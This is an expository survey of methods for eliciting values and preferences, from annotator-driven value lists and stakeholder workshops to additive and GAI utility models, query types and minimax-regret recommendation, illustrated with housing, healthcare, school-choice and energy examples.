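Interviews and photo elicitation suit a few dozen people, but public bodies sometimes hold thousands of written comments. *Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which a few annotators draw up a list of values from such comments while software chooses which comments they read. The method was tested on 59,461 Dutch comments about lifting COVID-19 restrictions and 3,221 about one municipality's energy policy. In both cases, citizens had chosen from a list of policies and could explain their choices.

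Each annotator first works alone, listing values she finds in the comments. The software represents each comment as 768 numbers, which are similar for comments with similar meanings. It uses them to show her the comment least like those the group has already read and the values she has already listed. A comment that loneliness kills more people than the virus might lead her to add mental health, with "loneliness" and "stress" as keywords. She stops when new comments no longer change her list. The group then combines its lists by discussing two values at a time, starting with the most similar pair, and writes a defining goal for each remaining value. The goal for economic prosperity was "being able to pay and afford what you need".

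Two groups of three annotators covered both subjects, COVID-19 and energy. Reading took each person a little over an hour per subject, combining the lists took each group about two hours, and the final lists had between 9 and 14 values. Two graduate students with policy training then rated how useful each value would be to a policymaker on each subject, without knowing which subject it came from. The values scored much higher for their own subject than for the other. When 52 online workers rated the values for clarity, about 81 percent of the values averaged at least 4 out of 5. But the workers also rated how distinguishable pairs of values were, and 14 percent of the COVID-19 pairs and 23 percent of the energy pairs scored below the midpoint, so anyone who wanted to weight these values would have to merge or redefine some of them first.

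Liscio and colleagues also tested whether different annotators would produce the same list, but the test was lenient. Workers tagged the same 100 comments with values from each group's list. For each pair of values, the researchers divided the number of comments tagged with both by the number tagged with either. Every value overlapped with a value in the other list, but two values tagged on ten comments each, with only one comment in common, would pass with a score of 1/19, or about 0.05. All six annotators also did research related to values, and nobody tried the method without the software, so the experiment can't show how well novices would do or how much the software helped. In an extended study, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) found that the resulting values were more specific to their context than general values and better suited to tagging comments.

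Values can be extracted fully automatically, but this produces more values than anyone could weight. *Values in the Wild* (2025) extracted 2,483 distinct human values from conversations with the AI model Claude. It counted only values that users stated explicitly, and more than half of the conversations contained none. If people usually leave their values unstated, annotators who can infer them are still useful.

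### Cards, chips and a blank card

An Axies list goes only as far as goals, so someone still has to find measurable attributes for them. Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, worked through that step for an app for people with the lung disease COPD (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease). The app estimates the risk of a flare-up from a questionnaire and three sensors, then recommends care at home, medication or contacting a professional.

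In a pilot workshop, three colleagues from the researchers' institute discussed invented scenarios about the app. They found it hard to name values but easy to give examples, which the researchers sorted into ten values. Ziegfeld and colleagues kept three of these: patient autonomy, patient well-being and pressure on healthcare. They used the literature to break each value into attributes, which they call "contributors". Pain and stress, for instance, are contributors to well-being.

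A pharmacist, a children's nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who has COPD then met for a second workshop. They chose the three most important contributors from a set of cards and placed them along an arrow, spaced to show how much more one mattered than another. They put coloured chips on a five-point scale for each contributor to mark which recommendations were acceptable at each level. Finally, they considered combinations and decided that the most serious contributor should determine the advice, so a patient with one alarming reading should contact a professional even if the others are good.

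The participants said pain was usually less relevant to COPD and used one of the researchers' blank cards to add shortness of breath, which went into the top three. They also agreed that the app should ignore staff shortages, although pressure on healthcare was one of the three values the researchers had proposed. A team that relied on the literature would have got both wrong, at least in this group's view.

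The paper gives two conflicting accounts of the rest of the top three. One includes lifestyle, and the other says the group left it out because it was too similar to following the prescribed treatment. If the second is right, people don't necessarily think a contributor is unimportant just because it's missing from the top three. The workshop had three participants, so it can show that the format works but not what COPD patients want. Ziegfeld and colleagues also say they don't yet know how to turn the results into a mathematical model.

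### Letting each person define the attribute

A blank card is enough when everyone at the table means the same thing by "shortness of breath". Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2010), in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, deal with words that people define differently. A parent who wants a "safe" car may be thinking of airbags and child restraints, while someone who drives fast may be thinking of brakes and roll bars. Their program treats "safe" as an unknown combination of features that the catalogue already records. The utility of a car *x* is then

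*u*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) + *b* × *c*(*x*)

where *r*(*x*) is the utility of its ordinary features, *c*(*x*) is 1 if this user would call the car safe and 0 if not, and *b* is how much safety is worth to her. At the start, the program knows none of these exactly. It can ask whether she prefers one car to another, or whether she considers a particular car safe. A preference is ambiguous by itself, because she may like the car's ordinary features or she may like it because she considers it safe. The program therefore has to allow for both explanations until other answers settle the matter.

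The program learns only as much of the definition as the decision requires. Suppose her answers have shown that she won't call a car safe without side airbags, and no car in her price range has them. The rest of her definition of "safe" cannot affect the recommendation, so there is no reason to ask about it. The most successful version estimates how far its recommendation could fall short of her best option because of uncertainty about her definition, and how far because of uncertainty about her other preferences. Its next question is about whichever could cause the larger shortfall.

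In tests with 20 yes-or-no features and definitions drawn from five of them, the program halved the largest possible loss after about 12 questions and found the best product after about 30 on average. But the users were simulations with fixed preferences, and real people contradict themselves. Boutilier and colleagues concede that the number of questions seems large, though they gave the program very little information about each user in advance.

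A housing program could use the same approach and ask the woman with the bad hip whether she would "have to ask" in a particular apartment. But it can build her definition only from features in its database. If the database doesn't include the curfews, the program can't learn that they are part of what she means, however many questions it asks.

### Options that nobody offered

Even if we know exactly how much weight someone gives each attribute, they may dislike every available option. Robertson and Salehi (2020) make this objection in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, using San Francisco's public schools as an example. From 2011, families could rank any of the district's 72 elementary schools, and an algorithm assigned places based on those rankings, subject to capacity and certain priorities. The district hoped for fairer access and more diverse classrooms, but by 2018 it had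 voted to redesign the system.

A ranking can't show why a family chose a school. A parent who puts the local school first may prefer it, or may have no car or school bus to get to a better one, and the algorithm treats both cases the same. The African American Parent Advisory Council objected that under-served students had to leave their communities to reach good schools, and asked for high-quality programmes in low-resource neighbourhoods. Parents can't express that request by ranking existing schools. Children from areas with the lowest-performing schools had priority and mostly got their first choice, yet many still enrolled in under-served schools. According to Robertson and Salehi, the schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice.

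They also point out that ranking schools takes tours, research and advice from friends, which favours families with time and connections. They would keep preferences, but suggest that families might weight factors such as distance or language programmes instead of ranking schools, have a say in rules such as the order of priorities, and discuss the system's design in public.

The Bochum study tries to widen the choice itself. Bergup and colleagues interviewed 16 people, including energy managers, students and a member of a climate group, and turned their objectives into 11 attributes, such as investment cost, staff needed and truck deliveries per year. An existing computer model found the cheapest carbon-free energy supply, with cost *f*\*. The researchers then had it solve a different problem many times:

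minimise Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, subject to *f*(*x*) ≤ (1 + *ε*) *f*\*

Here *x*ᵢ is how much a plan uses technology *i*, *f*(*x*) is the plan's cost, and *ε* is the extra cost allowed, from 1 to 30 percent. If the cheapest plan cost €10 million a year, an *ε* of 0.1 would admit plans costing up to €11 million. The *w*ᵢ are settings of 1, 0 or −1 that push the model towards different plans, and do not represent anyone's preferences. For instance, wood pellets and biowaste arrive by truck. Setting *w*ᵢ to 1 for the technologies that burn them makes the model use those technologies as little as possible, and −1 makes it use them as much as the budget permits. Repeating this for nearly all the attributes, and for each technology separately, produced 691 plans including the cheapest.

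Eleven stakeholders (one of them a pair who answered together) then gave their preferences. Ranked by those preferences, the cheapest plan came between 50th and 200th for each of them. No plan was in everybody's top tenth, but several plans scored nearly as well as each person's favourite, and every top-tenth plan made full use of deep geothermal energy and waste heat from the data centre.

It is less clear that the stakeholders' objectives improved the set of plans. The new method gave a clearly wider range of results on four attributes than the usual method, which varies one technology at a time. But for all four, the researchers varied how much equipment to install, while in the usual method they varied only how much energy each technology produced. Some of the improvement may come from that difference rather than from the stakeholders' objectives.

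This partly answers Robertson and Salehi, because the people in Bochum did not have to choose from a short list written by hand. But the modellers still decided which technologies to include. Interviewees suggested using heat from a nearby wastewater plant and building a heat store, and Bergup and colleagues left both out because they lacked the data. The model also left out reliability, which several interviewees considered important.

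In San Francisco, a model that could move programmes and bus routes within a budget might produce what the parent council wanted, but one that could only reorder the admission priorities would not. The district has used a model of the second kind. In 2014 Matt Kasman, then a doctoral student, simulated a proposal to give local students priority over those from under-served neighbourhoods, and officials rejected the proposal after seeing that it would make access less equitable.

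The questions would also have to change. Everyone in Bochum judged plans for the whole campus, while each San Francisco family ranked school places for its own child. To choose between new bus routes and new programmes, families would have to compare plans for the district, using attributes such as travel time and segregation. Weighting those attributes might take less time than visiting schools, but somebody would have to choose the attributes. Robertson and Salehi want that choice discussed in public for this reason. Generating more options would not help parents who have no time to take part.

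A team can at least ask every participant what she would want that isn't on the list of options, then either add it or publish the reason for leaving it out. In Los Angeles, the proposed program chooses among supportive housing, short-term rent assistance and services alone. An applicant might prefer that the agency help her sister rent a bigger apartment so they could live together. The program can't recommend this unless someone adds it as a fourth option, even if it has learned her preferences accurately.

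## Representing one person's preferences and asking for the numbers

Once a team has attributes and options, it needs a formula that gives each option a utility for a particular person, and questions she can answer to supply the formula's numbers. The team has to choose the formula first, because its form determines which questions make sense.

### The additive model

Most practical applications use the additive model, in which the utility of an outcome *x* is

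*u*(*x*) = Σ *λ*ᵢ*v*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the level of attribute *i* in that outcome. The *local value function* *v*ᵢ scores the levels of that attribute from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The scaling constant *λ*ᵢ, usually called a weight, is how much utility rises when attribute *i* goes from its worst level to its best and nothing else changes. If the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has 1, the weights add up to 1.

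Boutilier (2014), in *2534 Lecture 3*, gives the example of a car buyer with weights of 0.2 for colour, 0.3 for doors and 0.5 for engine power. Red and two doors are her favourite levels, so each has a local value of 1, and a 280-horsepower engine has a local value of 0.7. A red two-door car with that engine is therefore worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85.

The 17 housing attributes, with three levels each, gave 129,140,163 outcomes. An additive model needs only 34 numbers to represent preferences over them: a local value for each attribute's middle level and a weight for each attribute.

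The model is correct only if the person's preferences meet a condition. She must be indifferent between any two gambles that give every level of every attribute the same probability, however the levels are combined. Suppose there are two attributes, and compare two coin tosses. The first gives (*a*, *b*) or (*a*\*, *b*\*), and the second gives (*a*, *b*\*) or (*a*\*, *b*). Both offer an even chance of *a* or *a*\* and an even chance of *b* or *b*\*. If she is indifferent, their expected utilities are equal, and rearranging gives

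*u*(*a*, *b*) = *u*(*a*, *b*\*) + *u*(*a*\*, *b*) − *u*(*a*\*, *b*\*)

If we fix *a*\* and *b*\* as reference values, the first term on the right depends only on *a*, the second only on *b*, and the third is a constant. So the utility is a sum of one part per attribute, as in the additive model.

### A distant apartment with no bus

An applicant without a car is looking at apartments that rent for $500 a month. Some are near the shops and the clinic, others are far away, and some of each have a bus stop outside. Her utilities are 1.0 for near with a bus, 0.9 for near without one, 0.8 for far with a bus, and 0.3 for far without one.

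One coin toss gives her either the near apartment with a bus or the far one without, for an expected utility of 0.65. Another gives her either the near one without a bus or the far one with, for an expected utility of 0.85. Both tosses give her an even chance of a near apartment and an even chance of a bus, so under an additive model she would be indifferent between them. She prefers the second, because only the first can leave her far away without a bus.

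An interviewer who assumed the additive model might start from the best apartment and change one thing at a time. Losing the bus lowers the value by 0.1 and being far away lowers it by 0.2, so the formula gives the far apartment without a bus 1.0 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, when she actually values it at 0.3. If her present room is worth 0.5 to her, the program will recommend a move that leaves her worse off. The formula also fails if the interviewer starts from the far apartment without a bus. Adding the bus raises the value by 0.5 and being near raises it by 0.6, so the best apartment gets 1.4 on a scale that stops at 1.

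This is easy to miss, because she always prefers near to far and always prefers a bus to no bus. Boutilier's lecture calls this *preferential independence*, meaning that the order of an attribute's levels stays the same whatever the other attributes are. The additive model also requires the bus to be worth the same amount everywhere, but here it is worth 0.1 near the shops and 0.5 far from them.

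### Overlapping groups

A generalized additive independence (GAI) model deals with this by adding up terms for groups of attributes, called *factors*. Peter Fishburn worked out the conditions for it in 1967. The person must be indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probability to every combination of levels within each factor. If every factor contains one attribute, the model is additive. If a single factor contains all the attributes, the model makes no independence assumptions and doesn't reduce the number of utilities to elicit.

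Suppose the applicant also cares about rent, which is either $500 or $900. High rent is harder for her to bear without a bus, because she then has to pay for taxis. Distance and the bus interact, and so do the bus and rent, so we can write

*u*(distance, bus, rent) = *u*₁(distance, bus) + *u*₂(bus, rent)

The bus appears in both factors. The model still assumes that a lower rent is worth the same in a near apartment as in a far one, provided that both have a bus or neither does. If taxi fares from the far apartment made that untrue, all three attributes would have to go into one factor.

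The overlap causes a problem that the additive model doesn't have. The table gives her utilities for all eight apartments and two ways of splitting them into terms.

| Distance | Bus | Rent | Utility | First split, *u*₁ + *u*₂ | Second split, *u*₁ + *u*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | No | $900 | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Near | No | $900 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0 | 0.6 + 0 |
| Far | No | $500 | 0.3 | 0 + 0.3 | 0 + 0.3 |
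| Near | No | $500 | 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.3 | 0.6 + 0.3 |
| Far | Yes | $900 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0 | −0.1 + 0.7 |
| Near | Yes | $900 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0 | 0.1 + 0.7 |
| Far | Yes | $500 | 0.8 | 0.6 + 0.2 | −0.1 + 0.9 |
| Near | Yes | $500 | 1.0 | 0.8 + 0.2 | 0.1 + 0.9 |

The second split subtracts 0.7 from *u*₁ whenever there is a bus and adds 0.7 to *u*₂. Every total stays the same, but *u*₁ is now lower with a bus than without one, as if she disliked buses. Any other number would have worked as well as 0.7, so there are infinitely many splits, and the value of a single term has no meaning by itself. An interviewer can't ask her for *u*₁(far, bus), because her preferences don't determine one right answer.

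### How to give the terms a meaning

Braziunas and Boutilier (2005), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, solved this by building on a formula of Fishburn's. It starts from a *reference outcome*, a complete outcome that serves as a fixed point of comparison. Any outcome will do. The worst one is convenient and the person's present home is easy to picture. Here we can use the worst apartment, which is far, has no bus and costs $900. For two factors that share one attribute, Fishburn's formula is

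*u*(*d*, *b*, *r*) = *u*(*d*, *b*, $900) + *u*(far, *b*, *r*) − *u*(far, *b*, $900)

The first term sets rent to its reference level and the second sets distance to its reference level. Both include the value of the bus, so the third term subtracts it once. For the near apartment with a bus at $500, this gives 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.0, as in the table. With three overlapping factors, the formula subtracts what each pair of factors has in common, then adds back what all three share.

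The *canonical form* assigns these pieces to terms by a fixed convention. The first term is *u*₁(*d*, *b*) = *u*(*d*, *b*, $900), and the second is the remainder, *u*₂(*b*, *r*) = *u*(far, *b*, *r*) − *u*(far, *b*, $900), as in the first split in the table. This gives each term a definite meaning. *u*₁ is the utility of a distance and a bus when rent is $900, and *u*₂ is the utility added by changing the rent from $900 to *r* in a far apartment, with or without the bus.

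But all the utilities in the formula are for complete outcomes. In *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation*, Gonzales and Perny had represented the factors as a network and used it to guide the questioning, but their standard gambles described every attribute. This works with three attributes but is impractical with 26. Braziunas and Boutilier showed that most of the questions need to mention only a few attributes.

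Suppose the list also includes the floor and whether there is a lift, and these two form a separate factor. To ask about distance and the bus, the interviewer has to fix only the other attributes that share a factor with either of them. These attributes are the *conditioning set*, which here contains only rent. The interviewer says that the rent is $900 and that everything else stays the same, but doesn't need to say which floor the apartment is on or whether there is a lift, because these add the same amount to each side of the comparison.

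The interviewer holds the conditioning set at its reference level, finds the best and worst combinations within the factor, and gives them local values of 1 and 0. For distance and the bus at $900, the best is near with a bus and the worst is far without one. The local value of far with a bus is the probability *p* at which the stakeholder is indifferent between that combination and a gamble giving her the best with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. From the table, *p* = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. These local values work like those in the additive model, except that each applies to a combination of levels.

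Local values from different factors are on different scales, so some questions about complete outcomes are unavoidable. They concern the *anchor outcomes*. Each factor has two, which combine its best or its worst levels with reference levels for everything else. Leaving the floor and lift aside again, the top anchor for distance and the bus is near, with a bus, at $900, and its utility is 0.8. The top anchor for the bus and rent is far, with a bus, at $500, which is also 0.8. Both bottom anchors are the reference apartment, at 0. The scaling constant for a factor is the difference between its anchors, so *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are both 0.8, and the whole model is

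*u*(*d*, *b*, *r*) = 0.8 *v*₁(*d*, *b*) + 0.8 [*v*₂(*b*, *r*) − *v*₂(*b*, $900)]

The local value *v*₁(near, no bus) is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, *v*₂(no bus, $500) is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and *v*₂(no bus, $900) is 0. The utility of the near apartment without a bus at $500 is therefore 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.9, which matches the table.

The far $900 apartment with a bus appears in both factors, and its utility should be 0.6 in each. If her answers give 0.6 in one factor and 0.4 in the other, the interviewer knows something has gone wrong.

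A GAI model with *m* factors has 2*m* anchors, but only *m* of them need a question if the reference is the worst outcome. An additive model with *m* attributes needs the same number, so the extra work in a GAI model comes from the local questions.

### Four kinds of question

A standard gamble asks for an exact probability, and few people can give one. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, proposed four questions that ask only for a choice between two options. Two are local and two are about complete outcomes. They cite evidence that people can meaningfully compare outcomes with no more than five or six attributes, so they want as many of the questions as possible to be local.

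A *local comparison* query could be: "Suppose the apartment is far from the shops, and everything else is the same. Would you rather have a bus stop and pay $900, or have no bus and pay $500?" If she chooses the bus, the program records that *v*₂(bus, $900) ≥ *v*₂(no bus, $500). This is the easiest of the four queries because she doesn't have to think about probabilities, but her answer only ranks two values.

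In a *local bound* query, she chooses between a combination and a gamble: "Suppose the rent is $900, and everything else is the same. Would you take a far apartment with a bus stop, or a 50 percent chance of a near one with a bus stop and otherwise a far one without?" If she takes the gamble, *v*₁(far, bus) is below 0.5. If she takes the first option, it is at least 0.5, and the program can then ask about 0.75, the midpoint of the remaining range. She has to weigh a probability but doesn't have to come up with one. Each answer halves the range, so five answers narrow a local value to a range of about 0.03.

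The remaining two queries connect the factors. An *anchor bound* query describes a complete apartment, with one factor at its best and every other attribute at its reference level, and asks whether she prefers it to a gamble between the best and worst possible apartments. If she prefers the near apartment with a bus at $900 to a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the best, that anchor's utility is at least 0.7. This is the most demanding query, since she must keep three complete apartments and a probability in mind. An *anchor comparison* query asks her to choose between anchors from two factors, such as near with a bus at $900 and far with a bus at $500. Her answer shows which anchor has the higher utility. She still has to picture complete apartments, but Braziunas and Boutilier expect this query to be much easier than an anchor bound because there is no gamble.

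Their view of which questions are easy is a judgement, as they had not yet tried them on people.

### Bisection and swing weighting

Decision analysts, who usually meet the person face to face, have long used other methods to fill in additive models. *Bisection* finds a local value function by changing the level of the attribute. The analyst asks the person to name a rent between $900 and $500 such that a cut from $900 to that rent is worth as much to her as a further cut to $500. If she says $800, then $800 gets a local value of 0.5. The analyst splits each half in the same way, and after three questions has five points on the curve. Bisection suits attributes with a continuous range, whereas local bound queries deal with a fixed list of levels or combinations.

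Bisection also avoids gambles, which most people find a relief, but this changes what the number measures. The applicant may feel that $800 is halfway between $900 and $500 and still prefer a certain $800 to a coin toss between them, because she dislikes risk. A standard gamble would then put $800 above 0.5. Bisection is good enough if the result of each option is certain, but otherwise the gamble gives the right number, because the program will average the values of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

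The analyst can find the weights by *swing weighting*. She describes an apartment with the worst level of every attribute and asks the stakeholder which attribute he or she would most like to change to its best level. That change, or swing, gets 100 points, and the stakeholder rates the others against it. Suppose the stakeholder gives 100 to a cut in rent from $900 to $500, 80 to a cut in the wait from twelve months to two, and 20 to an extra room. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

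The weights depend on the attributes' ranges as well as the attributes themselves. If the agency drops the expensive apartments so that rents run only from $500 to $600, she may give the rent swing 20 points. Its weight then falls from a half to a sixth, although she cares about money as much as before. Asking "How important is rent to you?" without giving a range therefore can't produce a usable weight. The analytic hierarchy process, a popular method that compares attributes in pairs, can lead to the same mistake.

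When the reference is the worst outcome, the top anchor for an attribute is the apartment that swing weighting describes, with that attribute at its best and the rest at their worst. Asking which swing she wants most is therefore a comparison of anchors. Swing weighting then asks her for a ratio directly, while anchor bounds narrow it down through choices between gambles. The direct rating is much quicker, but she must be able to say, for example, that one improvement is worth four-fifths of another.

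An analyst can also use swings with a GAI model, but she has to divide each factor's points by the score of the best apartment, not by the total points. In the bus example, she would give each factor 100 points. The best apartment scores 100 × 1 + 100 × (1 − 0.75) = 125, so both scaling constants are 100/125 = 0.8. Dividing by the total of 200 would make them 0.5, which is wrong because the bus is part of both swings.

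### How far local questions get

In their 2005 paper, Braziunas and Boutilier tested local bound questions on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible configurations. The GAI model had 13 factors, each with at most five attributes, and 378 numbers to learn. The researchers simulated customers by drawing 30 random utility functions under each of three assumptions about how utilities are distributed, and used these functions to answer 100 questions.

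One program chose each question for its value of information. Another chose the factor and combination at random but still set the gamble's probability so that both answers were equally likely. The researchers measured the gap in utility between the recommended car and the best one available. Before any questions, the gap was about 13 percent of the best car's utility if the program started with no information about the local values, and just over 2 percent if it started with informative bell-shaped estimates. The first program cut the gap by at least half within 50 questions, while the second cut it by at most a fifth, even after 100.

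So most of the 378 numbers were unnecessary. But the researchers assumed that the program already had the anchor utilities, which require the hardest questions, and the simulated customers never contradicted themselves. Fifty questions is also about five times the length of the preference surveys Vayanos and colleagues described, though each question is short.

The 2007 simulations included anchor questions and used the same car-rental problem and a database of 186 apartments, described by eight attributes in five factors. In the car problem, strategies that used local bound questions reduced the largest possible loss of utility from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Local comparisons alone did less well overall but were very effective for the first ten or so questions. Only strategies with anchor questions reduced the largest possible loss to zero. A sensible interview would therefore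 begin with comparisons, go on to local bounds, and keep anchor questions for decisions where a small remaining loss matters.

### Numbers or rankings

People find it easier to give rankings than numbers, but in their 2008 survey, Braziunas and Boutilier argued for assessing numerical utilities rather than purely qualitative preferences. The argument is strongest when results are uncertain, because the sizes of the gaps between utilities can then change the recommendation, as they did for the housing applicant's rent subsidy. Numbers also make it possible to stop asking questions early. In the 2007 paper, the program keeps asking until the most the person could lose is acceptably small, and it can't work out the size of that loss from a ranking.

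Boutilier's lecture describes what happens when nobody has stated the trade-off. A company buys supplies from several bidders, and the cheapest combination costs $57,500 but gives one supplier, Joe, too much of the business. The buyer can't say what she would pay to reduce Joe's share by one percentage point, so she limits his share, sees the cost rise to $62,000, decides whether the change is worth it, and tries another limit, often hundreds of times. She is working out by trial and error how much weight to give Joe's share, using limits that were never real requirements.

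Rankings are enough if each option's result is certain and the agency only needs to know which option the person likes best. They also require weaker assumptions about her. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* cites strong psychological evidence that people's choices among gambles systematically depart from expected utility, and shows that the standard questions can be incompatible with a theory that predicts those choices better. Questions that involve no gambles avoid this problem.

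There are compact ways to store rankings too. A *CP-net* (conditional preference network) records statements such as "if the car has two doors, I want it in red" or, for apartments, "with or without a bus, I would rather be near the shops", each with all else equal. The applicant could make such statements in a few minutes, and they would show that she prefers an apartment near the shops with a bus to any other at the same rent. But suppose the only two on offer are one near the shops without a bus and one far away with a bus. Her statements don't establish whether the shops or the bus matters more to her. The agency would have to ask her to compare the two apartments directly, and such comparisons would become tedious if there were two hundred apartments.

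It is also possible to get numerical preferences without asking people about gambles. Gonzales and Perny's *GAI Networks for Decision Making under Certainty* adapts their procedure to decisions whose outcomes are certain.

### Choosing a model

If two attributes interact, a team should first check whether better attributes would remove the interaction, because many interactions arise when the list contains a means instead of the end it serves. The applicant cares about the bus because it saves her time and money. If the team replaces distance and the bus with the time it takes her to reach the shops, and adds taxi and bus fares to the rent, an additive model may fit.

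The additive model is the right choice when no important interaction remains. Seventeen attributes make 136 pairs, too many to test, but phrases like "only if", "unless" and "it depends" in interviews suggest which pairs to check, and the two coin tosses from the bus example are a quick way to check them. An interaction can also have no effect on the decision. If every apartment on offer has a bus stop, it makes no difference that the bus is worth more in some places than in others. Additive weights are also easier to explain, which matters to an agency that has to defend its decisions to the people it turns down.

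A GAI model is worth using when an interaction remains after the search for better attributes and affects how the available options compare. Braziunas and Boutilier (2006), in *Preference Elicitation and Generalized Additive Utility*, call additive models "often overly restrictive" but acknowledge that the alternative is much more complex to elicit. The effort depends on the size of the factors. With 17 three-level attributes, putting one pair in a factor and leaving the other 15 attributes single raises the count from 34 numbers to 38. A factor of five such attributes has 243 combinations, too many to ask one person about. Someone also has to choose the factors, which both the 2005 and 2007 papers take as given.

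A team may not need the full procedure even then. After a study with real users, Boutilier (2009), in *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features*, noted that additive models are "not realistic" but that the procedure for eliciting GAI models soundly "is overkill". This remark is one line on a slide, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests keeping the overlapping terms and asking simpler questions about them, without stating the reference level of every attribute in the conditioning set.

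The interviewer doesn't need either model when there are only a handful of options, because they can ask about each one directly with a standard gamble. Both models are also unsuitable for absolute requirements. If the applicant uses a wheelchair and can't climb stairs, the program should remove apartments with stairs before it calculates anything. Otherwise, if rent has a large enough weight, an apartment with stairs could outrank one without them.

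Software can also learn a utility function without anyone choosing its form in advance, including whether distance interacts with access to a bus. *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) describes such a system for people looking for a home, evaluated on rental listings from two large European cities. A neural network compresses each listing into a shorter set of numbers, a language model interviews the person to estimate her preferences, and the system refines that estimate by asking her to choose between pairs of listings. This approach suits someone choosing her own apartment, because she can ignore a bad recommendation. It is harder to justify for an agency allocating scarce homes, because an applicant who thinks the program has her preferences wrong can dispute a weight on rent but not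 a position in a compressed set of numbers.

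## Deciding on incomplete answers with minimax regret

An interview of ten or forty questions leaves many utility functions that fit the person's answers, and some of them favour different options. Minimax regret chooses an option without guessing which function is the person's. It picks the one with the smallest worst-case shortfall, measured against the best option under each function.

Leonard Savage introduced the rule in the 1950s for decisions in which nobody knows the state of the world. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) applies it to decisions in which the program has the options but lacks full information about what the person wants. Regret here is the utility the person loses because of that missing information, not the feeling that some economists have used to explain why people's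 choices violate expected utility theory.

### Three definitions

Let *U* be the set of utility functions consistent with the answers so far. The *pairwise regret* of choosing option *x* when *x*′ was available is the most that *x*′ could be better by:

*R*(*x*, *x*′) = max over *u* in *U* of [*u*(*x*′) − *u*(*x*)]

The *maximum regret* of *x* is its largest pairwise regret against any available option:

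*MR*(*x*) = max over *x*′ of *R*(*x*, *x*′)

*Minimax regret* is the smallest maximum regret that any option achieves:

*MMR* = min over *x* of *MR*(*x*)

The program recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret. We can imagine an adversary who waits for the program to choose *x*, then picks a rival option and a utility function that together maximize the regret of choosing *x*. The adversary may use only functions that fit the person's answers, so each answer leaves fewer to choose from. The rival it picks is called the *witness*.

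### Three housing policies

Suppose a housing service must choose one of three allocation policies. It has scored each from 0 to 1 on need (how far homes go to the people who need them most) and on speed (how quickly it fills them). Policy A scores 0.9 on need and 0.2 on speed, B scores 0.6 on both, and C scores 0.1 and 0.9. An additive model suits the official in charge, with a weight of *w* on need and 1 − *w* on speed, but nobody has asked her anything yet, so *w* could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The utilities are

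*u*(A) = 0.9*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.2 + 0.7*w*

*u*(B) = 0.6*w* + 0.6(1 − *w*) = 0.6

*u*(C) = 0.1*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*) = 0.9 − 0.8*w*

If the service chooses A and C would have been better, it loses *u*(C) − *u*(A) = 0.7 − 1.5*w*. This is largest when *w* is 0, so the pairwise regret is 0.7. Because all the differences are linear in *w*, the program only has to check the two ends of the range. The table gives each pairwise regret and the weight that produces it.

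| Policy chosen | Regret against A | Regret against B | Regret against C | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 (*w* = 0) | 0.7 (*w* = 0) | 0.7 |
| B | 0.3 (*w* = 1) | 0 | 0.3 (*w* = 0) | 0.3 |
| C | 0.8 (*w* = 1) | 0.5 (*w* = 1) | 0 | 0.8 |

The program recommends B because its worst regret, 0.30, is the lowest of any policy. B is the best policy only if *w* lies between 0.375 and about 0.571, which is about a fifth of the range.

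The service now asks the official whether she would rather have A or C. She prefers A if 0.2 + 0.7*w* is more than 0.9 − 0.8*w*, that is, if *w* is above 7/15 (about 0.467).

If she says A, *w* is between 0.467 and 1, and A can no longer lose to C. A can lose to B by at most 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.467 = 0.073, while B could lose to A by 0.3 if *w* is 1, so the program recommends A. If she says C, *w* is between 0 and 0.467. C can lose to B by at most 0.8 × 0.467 − 0.3 = 0.073, while B could lose to C by 0.3, so the program recommends C. Either way, the service adopts whichever of the two she preferred, and the worst regret falls from 0.30 to about 0.07.

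Either answer changes the recommendation from B to another policy, although B may still be the best one. If the service wants to eliminate the remaining regret of 0.07, it can ask her to compare B with the policy she just picked. Either answer to that question will show which policy is best and reduce the regret to zero.

She might also say that she can't choose between A and C. Boutilier and colleagues suggest taking this answer to mean that the two utilities are close. If "close" means within 0.05, then *w* lies between 0.433 and 0.5, and B beats both A and C throughout that range. Her "I don't know" would therefore have been enough to recommend B after one question, whereas an interviewer who pressed her to pick one would have ended up recommending A or C.

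### When there are billions of options

Three policies need only six pairwise regrets, but a database of 186 apartments needs 34,410. Each is a small optimisation problem of finding which of the utility functions that fit the answers most favours the rival. That is manageable, and Braziunas and Boutilier describe a shortcut in which the program tests candidates against a short list of strong rivals. It adds a rival to the list when that rival gives a candidate more regret than those already there, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of apartments instead of its square.

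Some problems have no list to go through. The car-rental problem, with its 62 billion configurations, has nearly 4 × 10²¹ pairs. Boutilier and colleagues therefore describe the available cars by rules, such as that no luxury sedan has a four-cylinder engine, and hand the search to a *mixed-integer program*. This is an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers (1 if the car has a certain combination of features, 0 if not) and others can take any value. Standard software solves such problems. The one here is to choose a car *x* and a number *M* so that *M* is as small as possible, subject to

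*M* ≥ *R*(*x*, *x*′) for every feasible car *x*′

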